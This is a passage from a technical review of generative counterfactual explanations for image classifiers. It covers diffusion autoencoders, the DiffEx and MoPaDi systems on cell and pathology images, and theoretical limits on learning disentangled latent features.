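Preechakul and colleagues tested what each of the two codes controls. When they kept a portrait's semantic code and drew new noise codes at random, only details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed. When they changed the semantic code, the portrait showed a different person.

### What the new decoder gains and costs

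They also compared reconstructions of 30,000 celebrity portraits that none of the models had trained on. Better reconstructions have a higher SSIM and a lower LPIPS and squared error.

| Model | Numbers in the code | SSIM | LPIPS | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, one w | 512 | 0.677 | 0.168 | 0.016 |
| StyleGAN2, a separate w for each layer | 7,168 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
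| NVAE, a VAE with many layers of latent features | 6,005,760 | 0.984 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, random noise code | 512 | 0.677 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, both codes | 49,664 | 0.991 | 0.011 | 0.00006 |

With both codes, the diffusion autoencoder reconstructs portraits far better than StyleGAN2 and about as well as NVAE, whose code is about 120 times larger. When Preechakul and colleagues edited a facial expression, the person's hair and background didn't change. GAN edits of real photographs often alter such details because inversion doesn't reproduce the photograph exactly.

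But most of this accuracy comes from the noise code, which has 49,152 numbers, three for each pixel of a 128 × 128 image. With a random noise code, SSIM falls from 0.991 to 0.677. A small reconstruction gap is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a VAE or a GAN, because the sign of disease that a classifier uses may be in the noise code, which the edits don't change. One could test this by decoding the semantic code with several random noise codes and scoring the results with the classifier. If the score for disease drops, the 512 editable features don't fully contain the sign.

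Unfamiliar images pose a similar problem. The diffusion autoencoder still reconstructs them well, but Preechakul and colleagues warn that the images' codes may lie outside the range the model has learnt, so edits may make no sense. With a GAN, a poor reconstruction would usually reveal the problem.

The semantic code is not designed to be disentangled either. Preechakul and colleagues used no penalty like a VAE's KL term because they wanted the code to hold as much information as possible. They move the code along a direction, which changes many latent features together in fixed proportions rather than one at a time. To find the direction for smiling, they train a linear classifier to recognise smiles from semantic codes and use its weights as the direction. Over 40 facial attributes, such classifiers reached an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.891 for classifiers trained on StyleGAN's w.

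Decoding is also slow. A GAN produces an image in one pass through its network, while the diffusion autoencoder used 100 passes for the results in the table. Even with 20 passes per image, an AttFind search that needs three million edited images would take 60 million passes. Trying thousands of latent features one at a time is therefore impractical, and the systems below use a handful of directions or a list of words instead. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) edits medical images with StyleGAN rather than a diffusion model, citing a report that StyleGAN2 matches diffusion models in quality and runs much faster.

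### Finding separate directions in cell images

Biologists often want to know how a drug changes the appearance of cells. *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to tell treated cells from untreated ones and explains it with a diffusion autoencoder.

The classifier enters the autoencoder in the same two places as in StylEx. Bourou and colleagues append its score to the encoder's output, and they add a loss that penalises the reconstruction gap. They then train a set of small networks, each of which supplies one direction. Network k shifts a code z by a step of size λ:

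$$D_k(z) = z + \lambda\,\frac{m_k(z)}{\lVert m_k(z)\rVert}$$

Because m_k takes z as its input, the direction can vary from image to image.

To make the directions differ from one another, Bourou and colleagues use contrastive learning, which pulls some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart. A further network, h, converts codes into a form suited to comparison. The difference between its outputs, f_i^k = h(D_k(z_i)) − h(z_i), represents what direction k changed in the code of image i. The loss is

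$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq k} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^l)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim measures similarity and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest pairs dominate. The loss is low if direction k has much the same effect on every image (the numerator) and a different effect from the other directions (the denominator). Another penalty reduces the covariance between the codes that different directions produce.

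DISSECT's disentangler has a similar purpose, but it compares images before and after the edit, whereas the contrastive loss compares codes. Two directions can therefore satisfy the contrastive loss while producing the same visible change.

The ranking closely follows AttFind, but it tests directions instead of single latent features and measures changes in probability instead of the logit. Bourou and colleagues trained ten directions for faces, so trying each one forwards and backwards takes 20 edits per image. For a classifier of male and female faces, the top-ranked directions shortened the hair, which raised the male score, and added make-up, which raised the female score.

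### What the drugs did to the cells

The first cell data set contains fluorescence images of breast cancer cells, with DNA in blue, the protein tubulin in green and filaments of the protein actin in red. Bourou and colleagues compared untreated cells with cells that had received the highest dose of latrunculin B, a toxic compound that disrupts actin. Three directions turned images of untreated cells into images of treated ones. One removed the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) and all but one nucleus. Another removed most of the cytoplasm but not all the nuclei. The third moved the nuclei closer together, dimmed the red channel and kept part of the cytoplasm.

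These changes match the drug's known effects, and measurements made with the program CellProfiler confirmed that nuclei cover less area in real images of treated cells. Bourou and colleagues call the directions well disentangled. The three directions do look different, but they all reduce the cytoplasm, and the first also removes cells. If the classifier's score rises along all three, the loss of cytoplasm could be the cause each time.

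The second data set shows cells treated with nocodazole, which scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure that packages proteins. Moving images along the leading direction towards "treated" scattered the Golgi apparatus, and moving them towards "untreated" gathered it together. CellProfiler measurements of real images support this, although the paper's text reports a larger Golgi area in untreated cells, while a figure caption reports it in treated cells, which fits the scattering better.

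In this data set, all the directions produced the same visible change. Bourou and colleagues suggest that the images, with only two colour channels, may have had too little else to vary. The contrastive loss may also be a reason, because it compares codes and not images. Decoding the directions and training a network to tell their effects apart, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did for DISSECT, would have made the duplication measurable.

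There is little evidence that the edits are faithful to the classifiers. The classifiers were right on 99.5% of reconstructed faces, 100% of reconstructed latrunculin images and 95% of reconstructed Golgi images. Bourou and colleagues take this as a sign that the reconstructions contain no artificial patterns that could sway the classifier. High accuracy can't rule out such patterns, because the loss on classifier scores can reward them, as in StylEx. The paper gives no accuracy on the original images for comparison.

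The only baseline is Global Counterfactual Directions (GCD), a 2024 method that also edits the code of a diffusion autoencoder. It trains the autoencoder without the classifier and finds its direction from a single image. The comparison uses SSIM between each image and its edited version, and KID (Kernel Inception Distance), a statistical distance from real images for which lower is better.

| Images | GCD: KID | GCD: SSIM | Bourou and colleagues: KID | Bourou and colleagues: SSIM |
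|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Latrunculin B | none found | none found | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Golgi | none found | none found | 0.032 | 0.69 |

The two methods have nearly equal KID on faces. GCD changed the classifier's score more, but it altered several properties at once, while the new method mainly shortened the hair. GCD produced no usable explanation on cells, which Bourou and colleagues attribute to its reliance on one image. They don't test this by giving GCD more images, and they don't report flip rates or average score changes for their own method. An SSIM of 0.22 for latrunculin means the edited picture has little in common with the original, as expected if most of the cells have gone.

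### Describing the edits in words

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) presents a different system, also called DiffEx. This system uses no latent features and needs no training for each new classifier.

1. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, receives a few example images and lists properties that vary in them. The list has levels. For birds, "beak" leads to "beak shape", which leads to "hooked" or "curved".
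2. Editing software called Ledits++ applies each property to a set of photographs. It steers Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image diffusion model.
3. The classifier scores the edited photographs, and the program ranks each property by its influence on the average logit.
4. The search starts with the broad groups, keeps the most influential ones and tries the more specific properties within them. It keeps a specific property only if its influence exceeds that of its group.

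For a property s, N photographs xᵢ and an editor g, the influence is

$$I(s) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} C(g(x_i, s)) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} C(x_i)\right|$$

where C is the logit for the chosen class. In the preprint, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), the formula instead takes the absolute change for each photograph and then averages. Suppose that adding a beard raises the logit by 1 for half the faces and lowers it by 1 for the rest. The 2025 formula gives 0 and the preprint's gives 1. The preprint's version catches effects that cancel out, but it also counts any random disturbance from the editing as influence. Both versions start from the original photograph, so they include whatever the editor does to a picture apart from the requested change.

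Skipping weak groups saves time, but the search can miss a specific property with a strong effect if its group looks unimportant on average.

The text-to-image model can draw whole scenes, which StylEx's models of single faces or leaves can't. Adding a tractor or a dirt road made a classifier of places more likely to answer "rural". Removing caviar or a plate's decoration moved a picture from "fine dining" towards "fast food". When the classes were cats and dogs, adding a collar considerably raised the score for dog. Kazimi and colleagues suspect that dogs wore collars more often than cats in the training photographs, which could be confirmed by counting the collars.

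They also changed properties in pairs. Changing only the lip colour or only the eye make-up hardly affected an age classifier's output, but changing both shifted it strongly towards a younger age. This combined effect would not show up in a ranking of single properties.

### What a list of words leaves out

StylEx finds a change that alters the classifier's score, and a person then has to name it. Starting with names removes that step, but the search can then find only properties that the vision-language model lists, however strongly the classifier responds to others. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to matter most in specialised fields. For instance, no grading scheme included the grainy blastocoel from the embryo study, and a model that had learnt from descriptions of embryos might not suggest it either.

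Some of the listed items aren't visual properties. The list for leaves includes "disease presence", but the classifier's task is to detect disease, so this edit amounts to switching the class. The list for retinas begins with "glaucoma", a diagnosis that doesn't tell a doctor what the model changed in the image.

Kazimi and colleagues point out that their lists are longer than StylEx's, with ten items for retinas compared with four. One of the ten, "soft exudates", is another name for the cotton wool spots that StylEx had already found. The StylEx column contains only what that paper happened to mention, and the two systems explained different classifiers.

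Editing an image with a word can also change properties the word doesn't name. If grey hair appears mostly on wrinkled faces in the text-to-image model's training images, a request for grey hair may add wrinkles. In the preprint's study, 50 people rated from 1 to 5 how well the edits left other properties unchanged. The averages were 3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces, only slightly above the middle of the scale. These ratings hardly support Kazimi and colleagues' description of unrelated changes as minimal.

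In a second study, 35 people chose which of four properties best explained an edited picture of a bird. They were right 88.4% of the time with the new system, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. But according to the preprint, participants using the new system saw the edited picture together with the property's name, while those using StylEx saw only the picture. The result shows that labels help people, but it is weak evidence of which system makes clearer edits.

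*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also starts from named properties. It builds a classifier into the diffusion model through a layer whose values stand for those properties, and users can switch each property on or off while the model generates the image. The method therefore doesn't need a separate classifier that works on noisy images. It is better suited to designing a new classifier than to examining one already in use.

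### Moving the whole code on pathology slides

MoPaDi, short for Morphing histoPathology Diffusion, gives up separate properties in exchange for edits that nearly always change the prediction. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, trained diffusion autoencoders on small square tiles cut from digitised slides of tumour tissue. They then trained classifiers on the semantic codes, and they edit a tile by shifting all 512 latent features at once:

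$$z' = z + 512\,\lambda\,d$$

Here λ is the edit strength. For a linear classifier, d is the weight vector, and for a non-linear one, it is the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to z. The melanoma team, too, moved along the full weight vector when no single latent feature stood out.

In many tasks, the labels are for whole patients rather than individual tiles. The classifier then takes all of a patient's tiles as input and learns how much weight to give each, a method called multiple instance learning. Žigutytė and colleagues edit the five tiles per slide that contributed most to the prediction.

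| Classifier | AUC in cross-validation | Edited tiles predicted as the opposite class |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of liver cancer | 0.96 | 100% at strength 0.08 |
| Two types of lung cancer | 0.91 | 98.8% at strength 0.06 |
| Two types of breast cancer | 0.86 | about 97% at the highest strength |

These flip rates are much higher than StylEx's 25% for cats and dogs, but Žigutytė and colleagues chose the edit strengths by raising them in preliminary tests until most tiles flipped. The edits also follow the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. The strengths aren't comparable between tasks, because in the printed formula a steeper gradient gives a longer step. They are more useful within a task, where tiles with scores close to the decision threshold often needed weaker edits to flip than the most typical tiles did.

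### Glands, mucin and stain

The most detailed test concerns microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of DNA copying errors that pathologists use as a biomarker in bowel cancer. The classifier for detecting high instability from tissue appearance reached an AUC of only 0.73, and 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treat the edited images more as an audit of the classifier than as evidence about the disease.

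Three pathologists reviewed 52 sequences of edits and marked features on a checklist. As the edits moved towards high microsatellite instability (MSI), the tissue lost its glands, grew in solid sheets and contained more mucin. Automatic cell counts also showed more immune cells. These are all known signs of MSI, but they appeared together, so we can't tell from the sequences which of them raised the score. The checklist also leaves out any change that nobody thought to include.

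The colour of the stain often changed as well. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which makes stain a possible confounder. To estimate its contribution, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair of tiles. One had the original's structure with the edited tile's stain, and the other had the edited structure with the original stain. With s for the logit, the share due to stain is

$$\varphi_{\text{stain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(s_{\text{stain}} - s_{\text{original}}\big) + \big(s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{structure}}\big)\Big]$$

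where the subscripts "stain" and "structure" mark the hybrid that takes that aspect from the edited tile. The formula averages the effect of changing the stain before the structure and after it. Suppose the original scores −4, the stain hybrid −3, the structure hybrid 3 and the edited tile 5. Stain then accounts for ½(1 + 2) = 1.5 of the total change of 9, and structure for the other 7.5.

In the 108 test patients, edits towards high instability raised the logit by a median of 8.9. Structure contributed a median of 7.4 and stain a median of 1.1. Edits in the other direction gave similar results. This is good evidence that stain plays a minor part in these edits, although Žigutytė and colleagues caution that their software may not separate stain from structure perfectly. The analysis also groups glands, mucin and immune cells together as structure, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

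### Three other classifiers and four raters

The edits might also change the prediction only because of a quirk in MoPaDi's own encoder. To test this, Žigutytė and colleagues trained three more MSI classifiers, each on features from a different large network for pathology images (UNI2, CONCH and Virchow2), and ran them on the original and edited tiles. As the edit strength rose, every classifier's probability for the target class moved in the intended direction, so the edits change something that classifiers built on other networks also use to predict MSI. The agreement is weaker evidence against confounders, because all the classifiers were trained on the same slides and could have learnt the same misleading pattern.

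The three pathologists and a trainee also tried to tell 150 real tiles from 150 generated ones. They mistook 41.7% of the generated tiles for real ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The edits are often convincing, but raters can still sometimes tell them from real tiles. When unsure, the raters tended to answer "real".

Some lung tiles kept features of squamous cell carcinoma after an edit had changed the prediction to adenocarcinoma. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely more on other features. Another possible explanation is that the noise code, which MoPaDi keeps fixed during the edit, preserves part of the original tissue. Decoding the edited semantic code with random noise codes would help to test this. If the squamous features disappeared, the fixed noise code had preserved them.

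MoPaDi also takes a lot of computing power to set up. Each data set needs its own autoencoder, and the one for bowel cancer slides was trained on four graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each.

### One direction at a time

Shifting the whole code uses a single direction for each classifier, so repeating it on the same image gives the same explanation. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* examines edits along separate directions. One of its test classifiers relies on two cues. Editing one cue leaves the other still indicating the original class, and the prediction flips only about half the time.

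For example, suppose the logit is 2a + 2b, where a and b are two cues, and an image has a = b = −1, which gives −4. Changing a to 1 raises the logit to 0, exactly on the boundary, so small differences between images decide which of them flip. The edit has moved the logit by 4, half as far as changing both cues would, but a flip rate of 50% can make the effect look weak or unreliable. Evaluations of single-property edits therefore need average score changes alongside flip rates. Otherwise, these edits will look worse than whole-code shifts because they leave other properties unchanged, as intended.

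The paper also measures how few properties an edit changes. It encodes the image before and after the edit with a separate network and calculates the Hoyer sparsity of the difference Δ. The standard formula, for a list of n numbers, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 / \lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. An edit that changes one number scores 1, and an edit that changes all of them equally scores 0. With 40 numbers, an edit that changes two equally still scores 0.92. A high average can therefore hide pairs of properties that always change together, and for an explanation those pairs matter most.

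Sparse autoencoders are another possible source of single features. They rewrite a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses reconstruction to interpret sparse features in images. A sparse feature that is active whenever a picture contains glands may describe the picture well, but a classifier's score may not depend on it. Testing this requires editing the feature and measuring how the score changes, as with any other latent feature.

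## Why one latent feature may change several visual properties

Feature 56 in the melanoma study changed both a cell's protrusions and its brightness, and one of DISSECT's traversals changed both the colour of a skin lesion and the surgical markings. A sharper decoder would not necessarily have separated these properties. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that one cannot tell from unlabelled images alone which of many equally good codes is the disentangled one.

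### A rotated code that produces the same images

Suppose a decoder builds pet photographs from two latent features, z₁ for muzzle length and z₂ for background. The two are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a new code:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The probability of a code (z₁, z₂) depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂². The new features are therefore also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. A second decoder can rotate u₁ and u₂ back and then do what the first decoder does, so it produces the same photographs with the same probabilities.

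Every traversal of the new code, however, changes both properties. Raising u₁ by 1 raises both muzzle length and background by 0.71, while raising u₂ by 1 lowers muzzle length by 0.71 and raises background by 0.71. Even so, we could not tell from any number of photographs that the old code was better. Rotating the old code by nearly any other angle also mixes the two properties, so there are infinitely many such codes.

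The theorem covers two or more independent latent features whose distribution has a density. The proof transforms each feature to follow a standard bell curve, rotates the result, and then reverses the transformation. For example, if two features are uniform between 0 and 1, an image with the code (0.84, 0.50) has the values 1 and 0 on the bell curve. The rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, which correspond to 0.76 and 0.24 on the uniform scale. Over many images, the new features are still uniform and independent of each other, but each depends on both of the old ones.

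A model can still learn a disentangled code, but the theorem implies that the images alone give no basis for preferring it to an entangled one. That preference has to come from something else, such as the design of the network. Locatello and colleagues call such built-in preferences inductive biases and stress that a bias helps only if it matches how the data arose.

Feedback from a classifier can separate the properties the classifier uses from those it ignores, but may still leave the properties it uses mixed with one another. For example, if the classifier's logit is z₁ + z₂, the single feature u₁ predicts the logit perfectly, and so do z₁ and z₂ together.

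### How much depended on the random seed

To test existing methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used the β-VAE and five related methods, tried six penalty strengths for each, and trained every combination from 50 random seeds on seven data sets. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. The data sets show simple objects with known properties, so the researchers could score how well each code separated those properties.

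On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. The quality of a single trained model's code therefore depends partly on luck. The melanoma team saw this too when they retrained their autoencoder.

Locatello and colleagues also tried to pick out the good models without knowing the true properties, but reconstruction error and the KL term were not reliable guides. Settings that scored well on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another in 59.3% of trials, which is not much better than a coin toss. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores don't always agree on which codes are disentangled.

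All these models were VAEs trained on simple images, so the percentages may be different for StylEx or a diffusion autoencoder.

### Uncorrelated features can still depend on each other

Many systems push their latent features to be independent, and some, like DISCOVER, only push them to be uncorrelated. Zero correlation is the weaker condition. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The same rotation gives four equally likely codes:

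| z₁ | z₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Both new features average zero, and their product is zero in every row, so their correlation is zero. They are still strongly dependent, because u₂ is zero whenever u₁ is not. A decorrelation loss therefore penalizes neither code, while a loss that penalizes any dependence also penalizes the rotated one.

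Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, relies on this difference. If the mixing is linear and at most one of the original signals follows a bell curve, independence is enough to recover them. If two signals follow bell curves, independence is not enough, because the rotated features are independent too. A neural network encoder can reshape other continuous distributions into bell curves before rotating them, so independence alone can never identify the right code for such an encoder.

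Even the weaker condition can fail for the codes that traversals start from. A VAE's penalty usually applies to codes drawn at random from the encoder's bell curves, while a traversal starts from the means of those curves. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally made the latent features less dependent on one another in the drawn codes but more dependent in the means. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlations between the means.

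### When properties go together in the data

Independence is also the wrong goal if the properties are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of body height and foot length. We can imagine either one changing alone, but in photographs, tall people mostly have long feet.

Let h be height and f foot length, both in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure). One code with independent features is

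$$h = 0.95\,u_1 + 0.32\,u_2, \qquad f = 0.95\,u_1 - 0.32\,u_2$$

Raising u₁ makes the whole person larger, while raising u₂ makes the person slightly taller and the feet slightly shorter. A disentangled code would use one feature for h and another for f, but those two features would be correlated. If the model's prior treats them as independent, the model will generate many tall people with tiny feet, who hardly occur in the data, and will fit the data less well. Träuble and colleagues prove that, with such a prior, a model can match the distribution of correlated data perfectly only if its code is entangled. An entangled code therefore fits these data better, whereas in the rotation example both codes fit the images equally well.

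To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on computer-controlled images in which they could correlate two properties. They scored each pair of properties for entanglement, and a higher score means the pair is harder to separate in the code. In 3D Shapes, they correlated object size with viewing angle.

| Correlation in the training images | Size and viewing angle | Median of the other pairs |
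|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weakest | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the models with the stronger correlations, one latent feature typically changed both properties in line with their correlation, and another changed them against it, as u₁ and u₂ do above. The effect was smaller on two other data sets, where the strongest correlation gave scores of 0.17 versus 0.13 and 0.20 versus 0.16. The problem did not show up in overall disentanglement scores, which average over all properties.

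More encouragingly, a model trained on strongly correlated images could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle it had never seen. The decoder could draw the two properties separately, even though no single latent feature changed one without the other.

Data sets for comparing two classes contain correlations of this kind almost by definition, because properties that separate the classes are correlated across the combined data. Suppose muzzle length and ear shape each average −1 in cats and 1 in dogs, and that within each species they have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. Over all the animals together, their correlation is 0.5. When a model is trained on both classes, an independent prior therefore favors mixing the same properties that the analyst wants to tell apart.

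In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) trained a network that converts an autoencoder's code into independent features that each follow a standard normal distribution, and back again without loss. To add a beard to a face in a CelebA photograph, they averaged the codes of faces with beards and the codes of faces without, then moved the face's code along the difference between the two averages. In three of the four faces they show, the apparent gender changed as well. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data.

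The correlation between beards and gender could have entered the "beard" direction in two ways. Beards and gender aren't independent in CelebA, so a code with independent features cannot give each its own feature. Averaging would also have mixed them, even in a perfectly disentangled code. Suppose a gender feature is 1 for men and −1 for women, everyone with a beard is a man, and 40% of the people without beards are men. The feature then averages 1 for people with beards and −0.2 for people without, so the "beard" direction also moves the gender feature by 1.2.

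### Whether people can name the changes

Despite these results, people may sometimes be able to interpret latent features. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, trained 480 VAEs on CelebA to compare their features with human brain activity. They kept the model that scored best on a disentanglement measure that needs no labels. It had 24 latent features, and the two researchers watched traversals of each one on 15 faces and wrote down what changed.

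They could label 16 of the 24 latent features, including those for smiling, skin tone and head rotation. The other eight either changed several properties at once or changed nothing they could name consistently. An ordinary VAE of the same size did worse, since each traversal changed several properties.

A count of 16 is generous, since two of the labels, "lighting/face width" and "3D rotation/lighting", name two properties each. The smile feature also sometimes added sunglasses, probably because people wearing sunglasses in CelebA tend to smile. The raters had built and selected the model, and the study reports no labels from anyone else.

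In *Heterogeneous patterning behavior emerges from human stem cell-based embryo model*, Jan, Evarts and colleagues (2026) photographed gastruloids, flat colonies of human stem cells that organise themselves into regions much as an early embryo does. A fluorescent marker showed where the cells produced SOX2, a protein that normally marks the centre of the colony. An autoencoder compressed each image to 16 latent features. The researchers describe most of these as "not readily interpretable", but feature 1 seemed to encode the colony's horizontal position in the image, and feature 6 the size of its central region.

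Even feature 6 had mixed effects, since raising it brightened the centre and the lower left edge of a colony but dimmed the rest of the edge. Jan and colleagues compared the edited images with the real image instead of its reconstruction, so decoding errors may explain part of this pattern.

The gastruloid autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct images and predict when they were taken, with no penalty to encourage disentanglement, while Soulos and Isik used such a penalty and chose the best of hundreds of models. Most people also have words for faces but not for the ways a stem-cell colony can vary. The ordinary VAE's poor result on faces suggests that the penalty accounts for some of the difference between the two studies' results. A gastruloid model with the same penalty would show how much is due to the unfamiliar images.

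### Labels for some properties

The simplest remedy is to label the properties in a few images. Träuble and colleagues found the two latent features in their trained models that mixed size and viewing angle, fitted a linear regression to predict the true size and angle from them, and replaced the two features with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, it fell to 0.15.

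The linear version failed when the mixture involved more than two latent features, or when a property such as colour had no natural order. It also requires someone to have already named the properties, which is easy for muzzle length and ear shape but not for the grainy cavity of a blastocyst. The labelled images must also include exceptions to the correlation. If nearly every dog with a long muzzle is outdoors, 100 labelled images may include too few long-muzzled dogs indoors to separate muzzle from background.

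### Pairs of images that differ in little

Pairs of images can replace labels. In the method that Träuble and colleagues tested, the program encodes both images and finds the latent features whose values differ most between them. It treats the remaining features as shared and gives both images the average value of each. The model is then trained with the ordinary β-VAE objective. Over many pairs, the loss is lowest if a change in one property requires a change in only one latent feature.

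The 360 models trained on pairs that differed in a single property had much better disentangled codes, often perfectly disentangled by the score used. This worked even though the pairs never broke the correlation. When object size differed, for example, the second size was still one that commonly went with the viewing angle.

The method needs a supply of such pairs. VAE-CE could make its own by hiding lines in drawings, and Träuble and colleagues suggest using neighbouring frames of a video. Video can provide pairs for only some of the properties that separate two real classes. A film of a cat provides pairs that differ in how far the mouth is open, but none in which the cat's muzzle changes into a dog's. Films of single melanoma cells could help isolate brightness, which fluctuates within minutes. No pair of hip bone images could show the same person with only the subpubic angle changed.

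Esser and colleagues train on pairs of images that share a property, such as two animals of the same species. Training makes one group of latent features similar in both images and leaves the others unrelated. On coloured digits, changing the group for the digit changed a classifier's output, while changing the group for colour hardly affected it. The method requires the paired images to vary freely in everything except the shared property. Two photographs of dogs share the muzzle, the ears and often the grass, so the features for "dog" would encode all of them, like the class parts used for hip bones and brain scans.

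### Preferences built into the network

β-VAEs often separate properties without labels or pairs, and the reason seems to lie in the encoder. It adds separate random noise to each latent feature. Träuble and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this favours codes whose features change the image in perpendicular directions. Two changes are perpendicular if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero.

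Take an image of two pixels. Raising z₁ by 1 changes them by (2, 0), and raising z₂ by 1 changes them by (0, 1), so the two changes are perpendicular. After the 45-degree rotation, the changes are (1.41, 0.71) for u₁ and (−1.41, 0.71) for u₂. Their dot product is −1.5, so they are not perpendicular, and VAE training can favor the original code for this reason. If z₂ had changed the second pixel by 2 instead of 1, the changes would still be perpendicular after the rotation, and training would have no such reason to favor the original code.

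The built-in preference therefore helps if the properties of interest change different parts of the picture, and by different amounts. It is easy to make drawings that meet both conditions. In a photograph of a dog, opening the mouth and lengthening the muzzle change many of the same pixels, and these changes don't necessarily cancel out. In experiments by Träuble and colleagues, the preference was also too weak to separate strongly correlated properties. StyleSpace's design builds in another preference, but it too leaves some properties mixed.

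### Theorems with stronger assumptions

Other researchers have asked which extra assumptions would make a code identifiable, meaning that the data determine it except for the order and scale of the latent features. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the main method uses an additional observed variable, such as time or the experimental condition. The latent features then only have to be independent once this variable is known. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists class labels among the possible variables, but the distribution of the features must differ enough between labels.

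With two classes, the class label may not be enough to identify the right latent features. In the example of cats and dogs above, muzzle length and ear shape are independent within each species, as the assumption requires. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one feature that averages −1.41 in cats and 1.41 in dogs, and another that averages zero in both. These new features are also independent within each species, so the class label can't be used to tell whether the original or the rotated code is right. The rotated code puts the entire class difference into one latent feature, so traversing it would change muzzle and ears together, just as switching a label does. If the spread of muzzle length and ear shape also changed from cats to dogs, by a different factor for each, the rotated features would be correlated among the dogs, and the label could be used to detect the rotation.

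Some newer theorems make assumptions about the decoder instead. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) require the latent features to change the image in perpendicular directions everywhere, which turns the VAE's preference into a strict condition, but they allow the features to be correlated. They argue that this is closer to what people mean by separate properties, since hair length and gender are different properties even though they are correlated.

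They also require that every combination of values be possible. They illustrate this with the position of a ball on a playing field, which can be given by two coordinates along the sides or by a distance and an angle. In both descriptions, changing one value moves the ball at right angles to changing the other, but every value of one can occur with every value of the other only if the coordinates run along the sides.

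*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) starts from the pixels that each property affects. Its simplest theorem assumes that no pixel responds to two properties. A weaker version lets the sets of pixels overlap, as long as neither contains the other, but adds conditions on how many pixels the learned features affect. Here too, the properties may be correlated. An ear and a mouth meet the simplest condition, but lighting and mouth opening fail even the weaker one, because lighting affects the whole picture, including the mouth. The stain on a pathology slide causes the same problem.

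Both theorems also assume that the possible codes form one connected region. This is plausible for a disease that develops gradually, where images exist at every stage between healthy and sick, but doubtful for cats and dogs, because no animal lies halfway between them. If the codes form two separate regions, the theorems could at best apply to each species separately, and nothing would guarantee that the same latent feature represents muzzle length in both.

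*Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) acknowledges that two common assumptions are hard to meet in practice: that an extra variable varies sufficiently, and that each feature affects only a small part of the data. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) therefore also studies what one can recover when the conditions for separating every latent feature don't hold. A partial result could be enough for comparing two classes. An analyst who wants to know whether a classifier responds to the muzzle needs a feature that changes the muzzle without changing the ears or the background, but lighting and camera angle can stay mixed with each other in other parts of the latent code.

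## Whether the edited images show what the classifier uses

Even if a latent feature controls one property and the classifier score moves with the feature, the property may not be what moved the score. Part of the change can come from decoding. With C for the classifier score, x for the original image, x′ for its reconstruction and x″ for the edited image, the total change splits into two parts:

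$$C(x'') - C(x) = \big[C(x') - C(x)\big] + \big[C(x'') - C(x')\big]$$

The first bracket is the reconstruction gap and the second is the effect of the edit.

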